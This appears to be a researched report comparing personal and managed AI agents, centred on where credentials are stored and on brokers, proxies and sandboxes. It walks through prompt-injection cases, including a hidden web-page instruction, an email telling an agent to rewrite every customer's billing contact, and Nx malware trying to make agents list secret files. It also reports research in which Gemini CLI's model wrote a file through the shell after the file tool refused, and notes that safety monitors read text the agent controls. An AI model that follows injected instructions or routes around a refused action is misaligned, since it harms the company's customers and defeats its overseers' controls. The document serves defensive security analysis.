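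Glass comes preconfigured. An employee signs in once through Okta, a single sign-on provider, and can then connect the company's tools with one click. *Inside Ramp's software factory*, a profile of the company by the software vendor Port, lists Slack, Notion, Salesforce, Zendesk and the data warehouse Snowflake among those tools. A sales representative can ask Glass to take context from a recorded call, add customer data from Salesforce and draft a follow-up. Every 24 hours, Glass also searches the user's past sessions and connected tools to update its memory of their work. The newsletter Department of Product reports that scheduled automations run on the user's laptop.

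To spread good methods, Ramp built a marketplace called Dojo, where employees publish skills. In Plaid's interview *Rethinking how business finance gets done*, Ramp's chief executive, Eric Glyman, describes the aim as "When someone gets better, everyone gets better." For example, one support engineer published a skill for investigating Zendesk tickets, which the whole support team can use. It retrieves the ticket history, checks the state of the customer's account and suggests solutions. Ramp keeps the skills under version control and reviews them like code. By April 2026, employees had shared more than 350 skills. A built-in guide, Sensei, recommends skills based on a person's role, connected tools and recent work, so a new account manager sees five suggestions instead of the full catalogue.

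Ramp's high adoption figures don't show that Glass achieved this. Ramp's *How to get your company AI pilled* (2026) reports that 99.5% of staff were active on AI tools and 84% used coding agents weekly. Those figures cover AI tools in general, and the earlier 99% describes the company before Glass existed. The count of 350 skills is more relevant because it shows that employees with personal agents do publish their methods, but it doesn't show how many colleagues used the skills or got better results with them.

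Dojo still shows that employees with personal agents can share what they learn. That sharing is limited, though, because employees have to remember to do it, and a finished skill leaves out the failed attempts and corrections that led to it. People reading River's public channels at Shopify can see those too. In *How to give AI company context and build a company brain* (2026), Ramp accepts part of this criticism, warning that context kept in one person's setup improves only that person's answers.

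That warning also helps Ramp sell Glass. *Ramp Unveils Glass AI Tool* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that Ramp was making Glass available to other companies. On its product page, *Glass*, Ramp promises a tool that "makes the entire company smarter". The April account predates that launch, so it is probably the better guide to why Ramp built Glass.

Ramp's employees also use shared agents. According to Port, they can ask a shared Slack agent, Ramp Research, questions about data, and its channel received 1,476 questions in its first four weeks, compared with 66 in the help channel it replaced. Ramp's coding agent, Inspect, lets several people work in the same session, and by May 2026 it was writing about 75% of the company's merged pull requests. Employees can reach both agents from Glass. Ramp's experience supports giving everyone a personal agent alongside shared ones, but it can't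 show how much people would learn from personal agents alone.

### Pasted keys, local tokens and centrally held tokens

Arguments about personal agents often treat three different setups as one. In the first, an employee pastes a service's key into a file on her laptop, where the agent reads it. In the second, she goes through the consent process and an agent on her laptop stores the resulting token. In the third, a central service stores a token for each employee and uses that employee's token for each of her requests, as Solace's platform and Cloudflare's portal do.

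| Question | Key in a local file | Delegated token held locally | Delegated token held centrally |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Do the user's own permissions limit the agent? | Only if the key belongs to her account | Yes | Yes, if the service matches her to the right token |
| Do actions carry her name? | Only if the key is hers alone | Yes | Yes, with the same condition |
| What limits the key or token? | Whatever its creator chose, which may include no expiry date | The scopes and lifetime that the service grants | The same, plus any rules in the central service |
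| How does the company cut off access? | It finds the key and revokes it at the service | It revokes the token at the service | It revokes the token and deletes the stored copy |
| Can her own scripts use the access? | Yes | Yes, if they can read the token | Only through the central service |
| Can malicious code on her laptop copy it? | Yes | Yes | No, because the token isn't there |

The arguments from permissions and named actions apply fully to delegated tokens, wherever the company keeps them, but they apply to a pasted key only if it is personal. If the support team shares one key for the usage database, each laptop has a private agent, but every query reaches the database under the same account. Responsibility is then as blurred as it is with a managed agent, and the company lacks the central control that a managed agent provides.

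The argument for giving skilled users freedom is strongest when the credentials are stored on their laptops, because any program there can use them. But so can malicious code. If the credentials are stored centrally, a script has to go through the service and follow its rules. This is somewhat less convenient for an engineer, but she can keep her editor and shell.

Central storage also creates the risk that the service will use one employee's token for another's request. Solace guards against forged requests by having agents check a signature on every task before they act for a user. The company considers this check essential to safe delegation, but it is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on for every component.

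For the company of 400, the pasted key is the hardest version to justify, because it is as exposed on the laptop as a local token and may have no expiry date or limit on what it can do. But delegated tokens can't replace it everywhere. Solace's platform still supports fixed passwords and tokens alongside OAuth, and where a service accepts only a fixed password or token, the company can only choose who holds it and whether the agent can read it.

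## The case for giving agents a sandbox but keeping the credentials outside it

An agent can use a key it can't read if the key is stored somewhere other than where the agent's code runs. Framing the choice as one between a managed agent and a personal agent obscures this option, because it combines the decisions about where code runs and where keys are stored. Engineers who build credential brokers make those decisions separately. The company of 400 could give its support analyst a sandbox where she and her agent run any code they like, and keep the keys to the usage database and the customer-record system on a server that neither can enter.

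Anthropic's hosted agent service lets customers decide where code runs separately from how the agent reaches internal systems. Customers can host the sandbox themselves. A separate feature called MCP tunnels, which VentureBeat described in May 2026, connects the agent to private MCP servers through a small gateway in the customer's network that makes only outbound connections. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) recommends a similar separation because developers should expect attackers to try prompt injection and data theft. Claude Tag and Shopify's Aquifer are built this way too.

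### Why Anthropic took the credentials out of the container

Anthropic started with a single container, which let the agent edit files directly and spared engineers from designing interfaces between services. But failures were hard to diagnose, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To find out more, an engineer had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data.

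Code the model wrote ran in the same container as the tokens, so according to Anthropic, an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. A hidden instruction on a web page could get the agent to write a one-line script with the same access to the tokens as the harness. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

Anthropic's engineers made the tokens unreachable from the sandbox rather than relying on narrower tokens. They divided the system into a session log, a harness and a sandbox, as Shopify's Aquifer does. They argued that choosing a safe token means guessing what the model can't do with it, and that such guesses go out of date as models improve. This is somewhat overstated, since a read-only token can't write to a database however capable the model is. The argument is stronger for broad tokens, where the harm depends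 on how cleverly someone combines the permitted operations.

The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, through a single operation, `execute(name, input)`, that returns text. If a sandbox fails, the model receives a failed tool call and can request a new sandbox. Code in the sandbox can't read the harness's memory or files, but the text it returns still goes into the model's prompt. Keeping the credentials outside the sandbox therefore protects them, but doesn't stop an injected instruction from reaching the model.

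### A token for a repository, and tokens in a vault

Code in the sandbox still has to use private services, and Anthropic built two ways to let it.

To give an agent access to a Git repository, whoever starts the session supplies the repository's address and a token. The service clones the repository while it prepares the sandbox, and the agent can then push and pull without handling the token. *Managed Agents*, a developer reference for the service, states that the token never enters the container, and that a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the request has left. Anthropic's engineers described this less exactly when they wrote that they wire the token into the local Git remote, which might suggest a configuration file that any script could read.

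The token's permissions still limit what the agent can do to the repository. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* advises customers to grant as little permission as possible, yet it lists the same scope, `repo`, for cloning a private repository and for creating pull requests. GitHub's fine-grained tokens are better for an agent that only reads code, because they can allow cloning without pushing.

For other tools, Anthropic stores OAuth tokens in a vault. The agent calls an MCP tool through a proxy, which uses a token identifying the session to find the right credential in the vault, then calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credential either. To open a pull request, the agent uses both methods. It pushes its branch with the repository's token, then creates the pull request through GitHub's MCP server with a credential from the vault.

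Many command-line programs expect a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a way to support them. The variable contains a placeholder, and the service replaces it with the real key when a request leaves for an approved domain. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* lists the cases where this doesn't work. A program may reject the placeholder because it has the wrong format. Programs that use the key to sign requests, as AWS's do, produce an invalid signature. If a program exchanges the key for a temporary token, that token arrives in the sandbox unprotected.

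The service replaces the placeholder in both a request's headers and its body by default, but customers can also limit replacement to the headers. If an injected instruction made the agent write the placeholder into a Notion page, replacement in the body could put the real key on the page, where anyone with access could copy it. Anthropic describes the headers-only setting as narrower, and most services accept a key in the headers.

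A vault must also match each session to the right person. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an April 2026 review by the blogger hi120ki, found that anyone with API access to a workspace could start a session with any vault in it. For example, Bob could have an agent read Alice's Notion pages with her token, without seeing the token himself. hi120ki proposes keeping employees out of Anthropic's console and giving them a separate page where they can connect only their own accounts.

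hi120ki also points out that the vault can't narrow an OAuth token's scopes. What customers can do is set each MCP tool to run freely, to wait for a person's approval or never to run. This limits the operations an agent can perform with a credential that would allow more.

### How Browserbase's proxy decides what its agent may do

Browserbase sells web browsers that agents can control. Its own staff use an agent called bb, mostly through Slack, to investigate faults, query data and write code. Each session runs on a temporary Linux machine. Browserbase currently runs the harness on the same machine, but is moving to a design that runs it separately.

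The sandbox starts with the address of a proxy and some short-lived tokens. When the agent needs the data warehouse or the customer database, it sends the proxy a session token, the name of a service, a method and the arguments. The proxy then works roughly like this:

```
handle(request):
    session = find_session(request.token)
    if session is missing or expired:
        return 401 Unauthorized

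    operation = request.service + "." + request.method
    if operation matches no pattern in session.allowed:
        return 403 Forbidden

    key = real_key_for(request.service)
    return call(operation, request.arguments, key)
```

If the support analyst used a system like this, her agent might request `usage.getMonthly` with a customer number and a month. The proxy would look up her session and check the operation against the session's list of patterns. A pattern can name one method, such as `support.getIssue`, or cover a whole service, such as `crm.*` for the customer-record system. The real key exists only in the proxy's environment, and the sandbox receives only the result.

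The model can't widen these permissions by asking, because they are stored outside the sandbox. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) argues that this is essential because designers should assume an attacker controls everything the model writes, and letting the model decide its own permissions would then provide no protection. When a session starts automatically, such as when a support ticket closes, Browserbase sets the permissions before the agent reads the ticket.

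Those permissions are broad. A session that someone starts in Slack gets full access. The example for closed tickets allows `crm.*` and `support.*`, which would include any method for deleting or overwriting records. The agent uses these permissions while reading text that customers wrote. Browserbase's claim that its system makes misbehaviour "structurally impossible for a given session scope" is true only of operations outside that scope. The company also adds limits at the services themselves, including a database role that can only read from the Snowflake warehouse.

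The published code, which is simplified, also doesn't check the arguments, so it would allow or refuse `crm.updateRecord` for all customers alike. The company of 400 could fix this by storing the customer's number with the session and refusing requests that name any other customer. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) recommends building the limit into the tool. A support agent would get a tool that works only on the current customer's data and doesn't take a customer number, so an injected instruction couldn't change it.

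The session token is a credential, and code in the sandbox can read it. The published code doesn't tie the token to one machine, so a thief who can reach the proxy from elsewhere could use it until it expires. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that binds each token to the program that received it. In their tests, a stolen token failed elsewhere unless the attacker could also present that program's identity.

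### Adding a key to ordinary web requests

Browserbase has to write a wrapper for every service, which usually takes less than an afternoon. A broker can avoid that work by leaving the agent's programs as they are and adding the key to their web requests as they leave the sandbox. Docker, best known for its container software, does this in its sandboxes, which run an agent in a small virtual machine on the programmer's computer.

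Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the host that checks whether a request is going to a configured service, and decides which header to write and what value to put in it. When the agent calls GitHub, the proxy takes the token from the computer's keychain and overwrites the authorisation header with it. The sandbox contains a marker such as `proxy-managed` instead of the token.

Encryption complicates this, because a proxy normally can't read or change an HTTPS request. *Agent Vault*, an announcement from Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, describes a solution. The company running the agent sets up the sandbox to trust a certificate authority belonging to the proxy, so the agent's program makes its encrypted connection to the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, removes any credential the agent attached, adds the real one and opens a second encrypted connection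 to the service. The company must also block every other route out of the sandbox, since code there can ignore the setting that directs traffic to the proxy.

An injected script could use the attacker's key to upload the company's data to the attacker's account on an approved service. Removing or overwriting any credential attached to the agent's requests prevents this.

This method works with most programs that send a key in a web request, but it gives the company less control over what those programs do. Docker matches credentials to domains, so a request to read a GitHub issue and a request to delete a repository would both get the token, and GitHub would have to refuse the deletion. A proxy like the one for bb can allow searches of customer records and refuse deletions even if the key permits both. Browserbase uses both methods, adding keys to requests for model providers and code hosting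 and using its own proxy for nearly everything else.

An HTTPS proxy could check individual operations too, because it can read the decrypted request. Infisical planned rules for this but hadn't built them when it released Agent Vault. An MCP gateway can check each operation, but only in MCP traffic. If the analyst's agent writes a script that calls the customer-record system's web address directly, the script bypasses the gateway unless the network blocks the call.

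Secrets can still enter a sandbox that has a broker. Docker warns that if someone logs in through OAuth inside a sandbox running a third-party agent, the real token is stored there. Docker's *Isolation layers* adds that an agent working on a private copy of a repository can still read the original folder, including password files that Git ignores.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own employer, Corvic AI. A request to GitHub succeeded although the calling code had no key, and a search of the sandbox's environment variables and 12 common file locations found no credentials. Requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive returned no credentials either. All 16 checks passed, but they were the vendor's own and didn't cover redirects or an approved destination controlled by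 an attacker.

In the same tests, a connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in a header, while the service required it as a parameter in the web address. No secret leaked, but the agent couldn't do its work. A company with 12 services has to get such details right for each one.

### Stripe's Toolshed and its coding agents

Stripe, the payments company, gives its agents tools through one central MCP server called Toolshed. It contains nearly 500 tools for internal systems and outside software, according to Stripe's *Minions*, and serves hundreds of agents. When an engineer adds a tool, it becomes available to all of them at once. Stripe configures each agent to request only a small set of relevant tools, because agents perform better with fewer.

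The best-known of these agents are the minions, which write code without supervision. An engineer usually starts one by tagging it in a Slack thread. The minion gets its own devbox, the same kind of cloud machine that Stripe's engineers use. It gathers information through Toolshed, writes and tests the code, and prepares a pull request for a person to review. Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week written entirely by minions.

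Stripe's engineers also work in devboxes, and the company encourages them to take over when a minion's result is only partly right. This addresses one complaint about managed agents, that a skilled user can't enter the sandbox to fix a small mistake. The tools can be managed centrally while engineers keep their editor and shell.

Within a devbox, a minion has full permissions and never asks for confirmation. Stripe considers this safe because devboxes are in its test environment and have no access to real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. A separate control framework prevents minions from using the tools in Toolshed for destructive actions. Stripe doesn't explain how the framework recognises such actions or which credentials Toolshed uses to reach the systems behind it.

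It is also unclear how much security the small tool sets provide. If a minion merely requests the tools it needs, an attacker who controls the minion might request others. To prevent this, Toolshed would have to refuse calls to tools outside the minion's set, and Stripe's account doesn't establish that it does.

Stripe's strongest protection is hard to copy outside software development. A coding agent can do most of its work on test systems, and a person reviews the result before it affects customers. But the support analyst's agent has to read real usage data and change a live customer record. Running it on an isolated machine would protect the rest of the company's network from the agent's code, but not the records the agent is supposed to edit.

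### Stealing a credential compared with misusing it

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extraction from misuse. Extraction is stealing a credential or obtaining anything derived from it that the service accepts, and misuse is using the credential for an operation that the user didn't authorise. A broker is good at preventing extraction as long as the broker itself stays secure, but it prevents only the misuse that its rules prohibit.

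Without a broker, credentials can be very easy to extract. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell configuration file contained 12 API keys, and on another agent's machine, any process could read the file that held all of that agent's credentials. Maiti's design moves the keys into a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through a proxy, within its limits on destination, rate and size, but can't steal the keys.

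Programmers use SSH keys to log in to servers and sign code. Docker keeps the private key on the host but lets any process in the sandbox request a login or a signature. Malicious code in the sandbox can't copy the key, but it can use the key to sign something the programmer never saw.

Hiding a key also leaves its permissions unchanged. Kenney and colleagues scored several risks out of 25 before and after adding their vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the small reduction for excessive permissions makes sense because a token that can delete records can still delete them when a proxy attaches it.

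Narrower permissions reduce misuse. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controls an agent that has received part of another agent's task. The attacker could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated company when agents passed one broad token between them, but an average of only 1.5 when each task had its own narrow grant. The simulation generated those grants itself, so it shows that a broker can enforce narrow permissions once they exist. A real company would still have to work out which permissions each task needs.

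Yu and colleagues propose that the user approve each operation. The existing credential proxies they compare keep secrets from the agent to varying degrees, but none ties the user's approval to a particular operation. In their protocol, the agent proposes an exact operation, such as changing one field in one record. The user approves it with a cryptographic signature from her own device, and a separate service that holds the secret carries out only what she signed. This would prevent a hidden change to another record, as long as she read the request before signing. However, an analyst who updates 30 records a day would have to approve 30 requests.

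### A hidden instruction in the analyst's customer record

Suppose the analyst asks her agent to add last month's usage to customer 1042's record. The record includes an email with instructions to change every customer's billing contact to an outside address, and the agent follows them. Her account can edit any customer record, so the record system would accept those changes even if the agent uses her own access.

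The result depends on where the key is and what the broker checks:

| Arrangement | Can injected code copy the key? | Can the agent change other customers' records? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Key inside the sandbox | Yes | Yes, and the attacker can continue from another machine until someone revokes the key |
| Proxy that adds the key for an approved domain | No | Yes, because every change goes to the approved domain |
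| Proxy that checks the service and method | No | Yes, because the analyst's task needs the method for updating records |
| Proxy that also checks the customer's number | No | No, if the session allows only customer 1042 |

A broker that checks only the method would still be useful. It could stop the agent from deleting records or changing anyone's permissions, which the analyst's task doesn't require. It could also limit the session to one update, so that the agent couldn't update the whole customer list.

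Even the strictest proxy in the table would let the agent change customer 1042's billing contact. To prevent that, the company could offer a tool that writes only to the usage field, and have the broker take the figure directly from the usage database so the model can't alter it. Each restriction makes the agent safer for this task but less useful for others, which is the main drawback of narrow tools.

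If someone notices the attack, ending the session stops further changes through that sandbox. The company doesn't have to replace the key, because it was kept outside the sandbox and the attacker never had a copy. But the email is still in the record. If another analyst's agent opens it the next day, that agent may follow the same instruction in a new, valid session, so the company also has to remove the email or keep agents from reading it.

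## What an attacker gains from a user's machine or sandbox

If the 400-person company gives every employee an agent with its own keys for 12 services, it could end up storing thousands of credentials instead of a dozen. Supporters of managed agents conclude that personal agents enlarge the attack surface.

The risk from an agent should be measured against what an attacker could already steal from the machine. With or without an agent, the support analyst's laptop has a login for the customer-record system, and a programmer's usually has an SSH key, a GitHub token and a cloud login. A personal agent adds credentials and programs that can read them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) points out that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, where the model, the programs it starts and any malware on the same account can read them.

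### Where three coding agents check access

Operating systems took decades to develop ways of keeping programs from interfering with each other. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of those protections exist inside an agent. It takes 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks, including memory limits, process isolation and audit trails, and looks for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature.

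Li and colleagues found no counterpart for 65 of the 116. Only 11 work much as they do in an operating system, and 14 exist but behave differently. The other 26 are weakened, because protection depends on the model obeying an instruction or on a check that can be bypassed by another route. They consider these 26 the most dangerous, because the system looks protected.

The title overstates the problem slightly, because Ring 0 is the processor mode reserved for the core of an operating system, and an agent on the analyst's laptop has only her authority. But that authority has no further levels, so her request, a customer's email and a downloaded skill can all lead to actions with the same permissions.

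The count of 65 is based more on judgement than on measurement. For 84 of the mechanisms, the researchers relied on their own analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 in 13 experiments, choosing mainly cases that documentation couldn't settle. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven and changed the verdict for two.

The experiments ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, in containers with no internet access. All three used the same OpenAI model, so the results describe the harnesses and not Anthropic's or Google's models. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, to test what the harness blocks regardless of what a model does. In others, the model chose its own actions, with five runs per condition.

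| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| File tool refuses to write outside the project in bypass mode | No | No | Yes |
| Shell can write there in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shell can reach an internal host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model reached that host when it chose its own actions | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Model printed another process's secret when asked | 4 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5, because it masked the secret |

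The first two rows describe agents in bypass mode, which switches off their usual protections. By default, Codex CLI runs commands in an operating-system sandbox and Claude Code asks for approval. But people who want an agent to work unattended, as Stripe's minions do, have a reason to turn approvals off.

In all three products, the access checks are in individual tools rather than around the whole process. In all five runs of Gemini CLI with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused the write. The model did this to finish its task, with no attacker involved, which suggests that a check on one tool gives little protection when the agent also has a shell.

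Agents also pass their permissions to sub-agents, which they start to do part of a task. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project if and only if its parent could. An injected instruction can also outlast a session if it gets into the agent's saved notes. All three products load these notes into the model's input at the next session, and they load notes in the user-level file in every project.

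Some products have a second model approve or refuse the agent's actions. The monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI blocked the action every time the researchers made the monitoring model fail. However, both monitors read text that the agent controls, and the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could use that text to get a harmful action approved.

Li and colleagues measured which actions the harnesses leave open, not how often attacks succeed. They also ran each condition only five times. By their own calculation, even something that happened in all five runs could have a true rate as low as 57%.

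### Credentials that every tool process can read

The experiments' most important result for personal agents is that, under all three harnesses, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys. Environment variables are named settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. Gemini CLI's agent masked the secret before printing it, but the masking came from the model, and the harness would have let the secret through.

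Local MCP servers usually get their credentials this way. If the analyst's agent starts 12 local servers under her account, one for each service, the least trustworthy of them may be able to read the keys of the other 11. The company would then have to trust every server with all 12 services, even though each needs only one. Operating systems differ in how much information one process can read about another, so the company should test whether this is possible on its own laptops.

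Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their own experiments by keeping the key for the OpenAI model outside the containers and sending requests through a relay, much as a credential broker would.

### How common exposed credentials are

Two sets of figures appear often in arguments about MCP, including Ganesan's. The first is from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* by Skverer (2025), who works for Astrix, a company that sells security for software accounts. By his count, 88% of open-source MCP servers need credentials, 53% use long-lived API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

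Astrix collected 5,205 code repositories and had a language model read each one's README file, the page that explains how to install and use the code. About 30% did not contain real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 servers. The model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of the servers. Among those it could classify, about one in seven used OAuth.

These figures describe what programmers published by October 2025, not what companies run today. A company that connects its agents to a few large vendors' remote servers may use OAuth for nearly all of them. But Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that some static keys are unavoidable because many services don't support OAuth.

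Astrix's remedy is a program that fetches a server's key from a vault and puts it in the server's environment variables. This keeps the key out of configuration files, and Skverer writes that it leaves no exposed secrets on the machine. But the results from Li and colleagues suggest that other processes could still read the key while the server runs.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that it found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, which tell users to paste keys directly into those files.

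The valid secrets vary a lot in importance. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which can give a thief direct access to data. About a third were keys for three web search and scraping services, where the most likely harm is a large bill. The total is also small compared with the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found in public GitHub commits in 2025.

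GitGuardian counted files that people had published, usually by mistake, and neither count measures how many keys are on employees' laptops. A key can stay in a laptop's configuration file for years without appearing on GitHub. GitGuardian also retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Users report similar problems. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about the security of OpenClaw, a self-hosted personal agent. It identified 521 instances of weaknesses, mostly in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. One post described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, credentials in plain text and inadequate logs. The reports are not confirmed attacks, and a company that configures its employees' agents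 centrally could avoid many of these mistakes.

### MCP servers that read files beyond their purpose

A local MCP server normally runs with all of its user's file permissions, even if its tools need only one folder. When the analyst approves a tool call's operation and arguments, her approval doesn't limit which files the server can open. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for servers in which an attacker could exploit this extra access by influencing a tool's arguments.

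The researchers started with 21,097 listings from nine registries. They classified 4,806 servers after excluding listings that weren't open source, ran remotely or wouldn't start. Of these servers, 787 (16.4%) could work with files although file access wasn't their stated category. This mismatch only suggests that a server needs further checking, because some servers have a good reason to save files, such as storing notes.

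To confirm a flaw, Huang and colleagues estimated which files a tool legitimately needed and planted a fake credential somewhere else. They then ran three tests:

1. A malicious request without a sandbox had to expose the fake credential.
2. An ordinary request inside a sandbox had to work.
3. The malicious request inside the same sandbox had to fail to expose the credential.

They confirmed 150 cases and selected 13 findings to report to the servers' developers. Two were in Anthropic's Git server, which lets agents work with code repositories. One of the server's tools didn't check that the files it added to a repository came from inside the repository's folder, so an attacker could get an agent to display a private key stored elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

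The 150 cases show that the danger is real, but not how common it is among MCP servers in general. They also don't show how often prompt injection would succeed, because the tests assumed that the agent would make the malicious request. Some of the 150 may involve access that a developer intended, since a language model drafted the limits on what each tool should reach, and Huang and colleagues haven't measured how accurate those limits are.

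### The Nx compromise and its successors

Malicious software packages give attackers a more direct route to a developer's credentials, with no need to trick an agent. In August 2025, attackers stole a publishing token for Nx, a software build tool downloaded more than 4 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Target Popular Nx Build System in First AI-Weaponized Supply Chain Attack*. They used the token to release versions of Nx containing malware that searched developers' machines for secrets.

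The malware posted what it found to public GitHub repositories, where researchers could count it. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) reports 2,349 different secrets from 1,079 systems. About half of the secrets were still valid when GitGuardian checked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public.

The malware also tried to get AI agents already installed on the machines to list files likely to contain secrets. A third of the compromised systems had such an agent. Of the 366 systems where the malware tried this, only 95 produced the list. GitGuardian's analysis suggests that many of the agents refused, and some explained that the request looked like credential theft.

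The agents probably contributed little to the overall theft. The malware had its own routines for searching common file locations and environment variables, and it took tokens for GitHub and npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages) that many programmers would have had without an agent. The attack is strong evidence that developers' machines contain valuable secrets, but much weaker evidence that personal agents put them there.

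Later attackers have aimed more directly at people who use agents. SecurityWeek reported that in February 2026 someone released 19 malicious npm packages, some posing as Claude Code and OpenClaw. The malware used stolen npm and GitHub credentials to spread. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto* (2026) describes a component called McpInject that targeted AI coding assistants.

Attackers steal keys from build servers as well as personal machines. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised by the second wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages, and found 33,185 different secrets. Of those machines, 59% were automated build servers. A company that moved all its agents off laptops would still have to protect its build servers.

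### Is the harm limited to one person's access?

Supporters of personal agents reply that an attacker who takes over one machine gets only what its user can reach. An incident at OpenAI in May 2026 partly supports them. A malicious version of TanStack, a common open-source library, compromised two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from some code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or production systems.

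But the two people had access to repositories containing the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates, but it had to replace them, and everyone using its Mac applications had to update by 12 June.

One person's access can also be very broad. Hackers stole roughly 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub after a single employee installed a malicious extension for a code editor, according to The Next Web's *GitHub confirms hackers stole thousands of internal code repositories*. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious bug report led an agent to copy material from private repositories into a public pull request. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach.

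Attackers can then use one person's access to get more. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* describes a company hit by the Nx attack, where a developer lost a GitHub token when a code editor plugin updated itself. The attackers used the token to explore the company's repositories, then obtained a service account's credentials from the company's automated build system. That system could create administrators in the company's Amazon cloud. In less than 72 hours, the attackers had full administrator rights there. They then copied files and shut down production servers and databases.

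The developer's permissions didn't limit the harm, because they gave the attacker a way into a system with much greater permissions. This is less of a danger for the support analyst, who presumably can't change how the company builds its software. For programmers and administrators, the company should consider both what their access allows directly and what further access it could lead to.

The reply also depends on attackers taking over one machine at a time. A malicious update to a popular package can reach many machines at once, as happened with Nx. If 20 of the company's programmers install it, the attacker gets the combined access of all 20.

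Even without such an update, having many machines makes at least one compromise likely. If each of the 400 laptops had an illustrative 0.5% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 87%, and the expected number would be two. The company should therefore plan for the loss of a laptop's credentials rather than rely on preventing it.

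### How much short-lived tokens and local sandboxes help

Short-lived tokens would have reduced the harm from the Nx attack. Half of the stolen secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them, and tokens that lasted an hour would mostly have expired by then. Google recommends GitHub tokens with short lifetimes and access only to specific repositories, and judges that a narrower token would have limited how far the attackers could get after stealing it.

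Short-lived credentials help less against someone who acts quickly or stays on the machine. In one intrusion that Google describes, the stolen GitHub token was first misused on the day of the theft. The Amazon credentials were already temporary, but the attackers controlled a system that could issue them. In another intrusion that Google describes, attackers installed a backdoor partly to get around a token's expiry, and eventually stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

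Short-lived tokens offer little protection if the analyst's agent renews them automatically, because malware on the laptop can usually copy the renewal credentials. A broker avoids this by keeping those credentials off the laptop.

Ganesan proposes keeping the agent's keys in the laptop's security hardware, so that malware can't copy them, and issuing short-lived tokens that work only with those keys. Malware on the laptop could still submit a request for the hardware to approve. The design calls for refusing requests from programs that don't belong to the agent, but Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't reliably identify which program sent a request. He hasn't built a full version, so there are no measurements of how well it works.

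In the study by Huang and colleagues, a local sandbox stopped all 150 confirmed attacks while normal requests continued to work. They counted a case only if both were true, so the study can't show what proportion of attacks a sandbox would stop. It does show that a sandbox can stop this kind of attack without breaking the tool.

The protection a sandbox gives depends on what runs inside it. A sandbox around an agent limits the damage the agent can do to the laptop, but it wouldn't have stopped the Nx malware in Google's case, which arrived through a code editor. To stop the malware, the company would have to put the editor and package installation inside the sandbox too, and keep valuable credentials out of it. Stripe's devboxes come close to this, since engineers do their own programming on isolated machines. OpenAI had begun taking a simpler precaution, making its machines wait before accepting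 newly released packages, but the two compromised devices weren't yet set up to do this.

### A measurement that would settle the question

The incidents can't show how much risk personal agents add, because there is no comparison group. For example, GitGuardian found AI tools on a third of the systems compromised in the Nx attack. If a third of all Nx users had such tools, that figure would not be evidence that the tools increased risk.

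A company could measure the difference with a controlled exercise. It would assign employees with similar jobs at random to one of three setups: a personal agent with keys on the laptop, a personal agent with a broker, or only a managed agent. Security testers would then run the same harmless imitation of credential-stealing malware on a sample of machines from each group. They would record:

- which working credentials they could copy, and which of those were there only because of the agent
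- how many still worked after an hour, a day and a week
- which of the 12 services they could reach within 72 hours, including through other systems
- what they could do through the agent without copying a credential.

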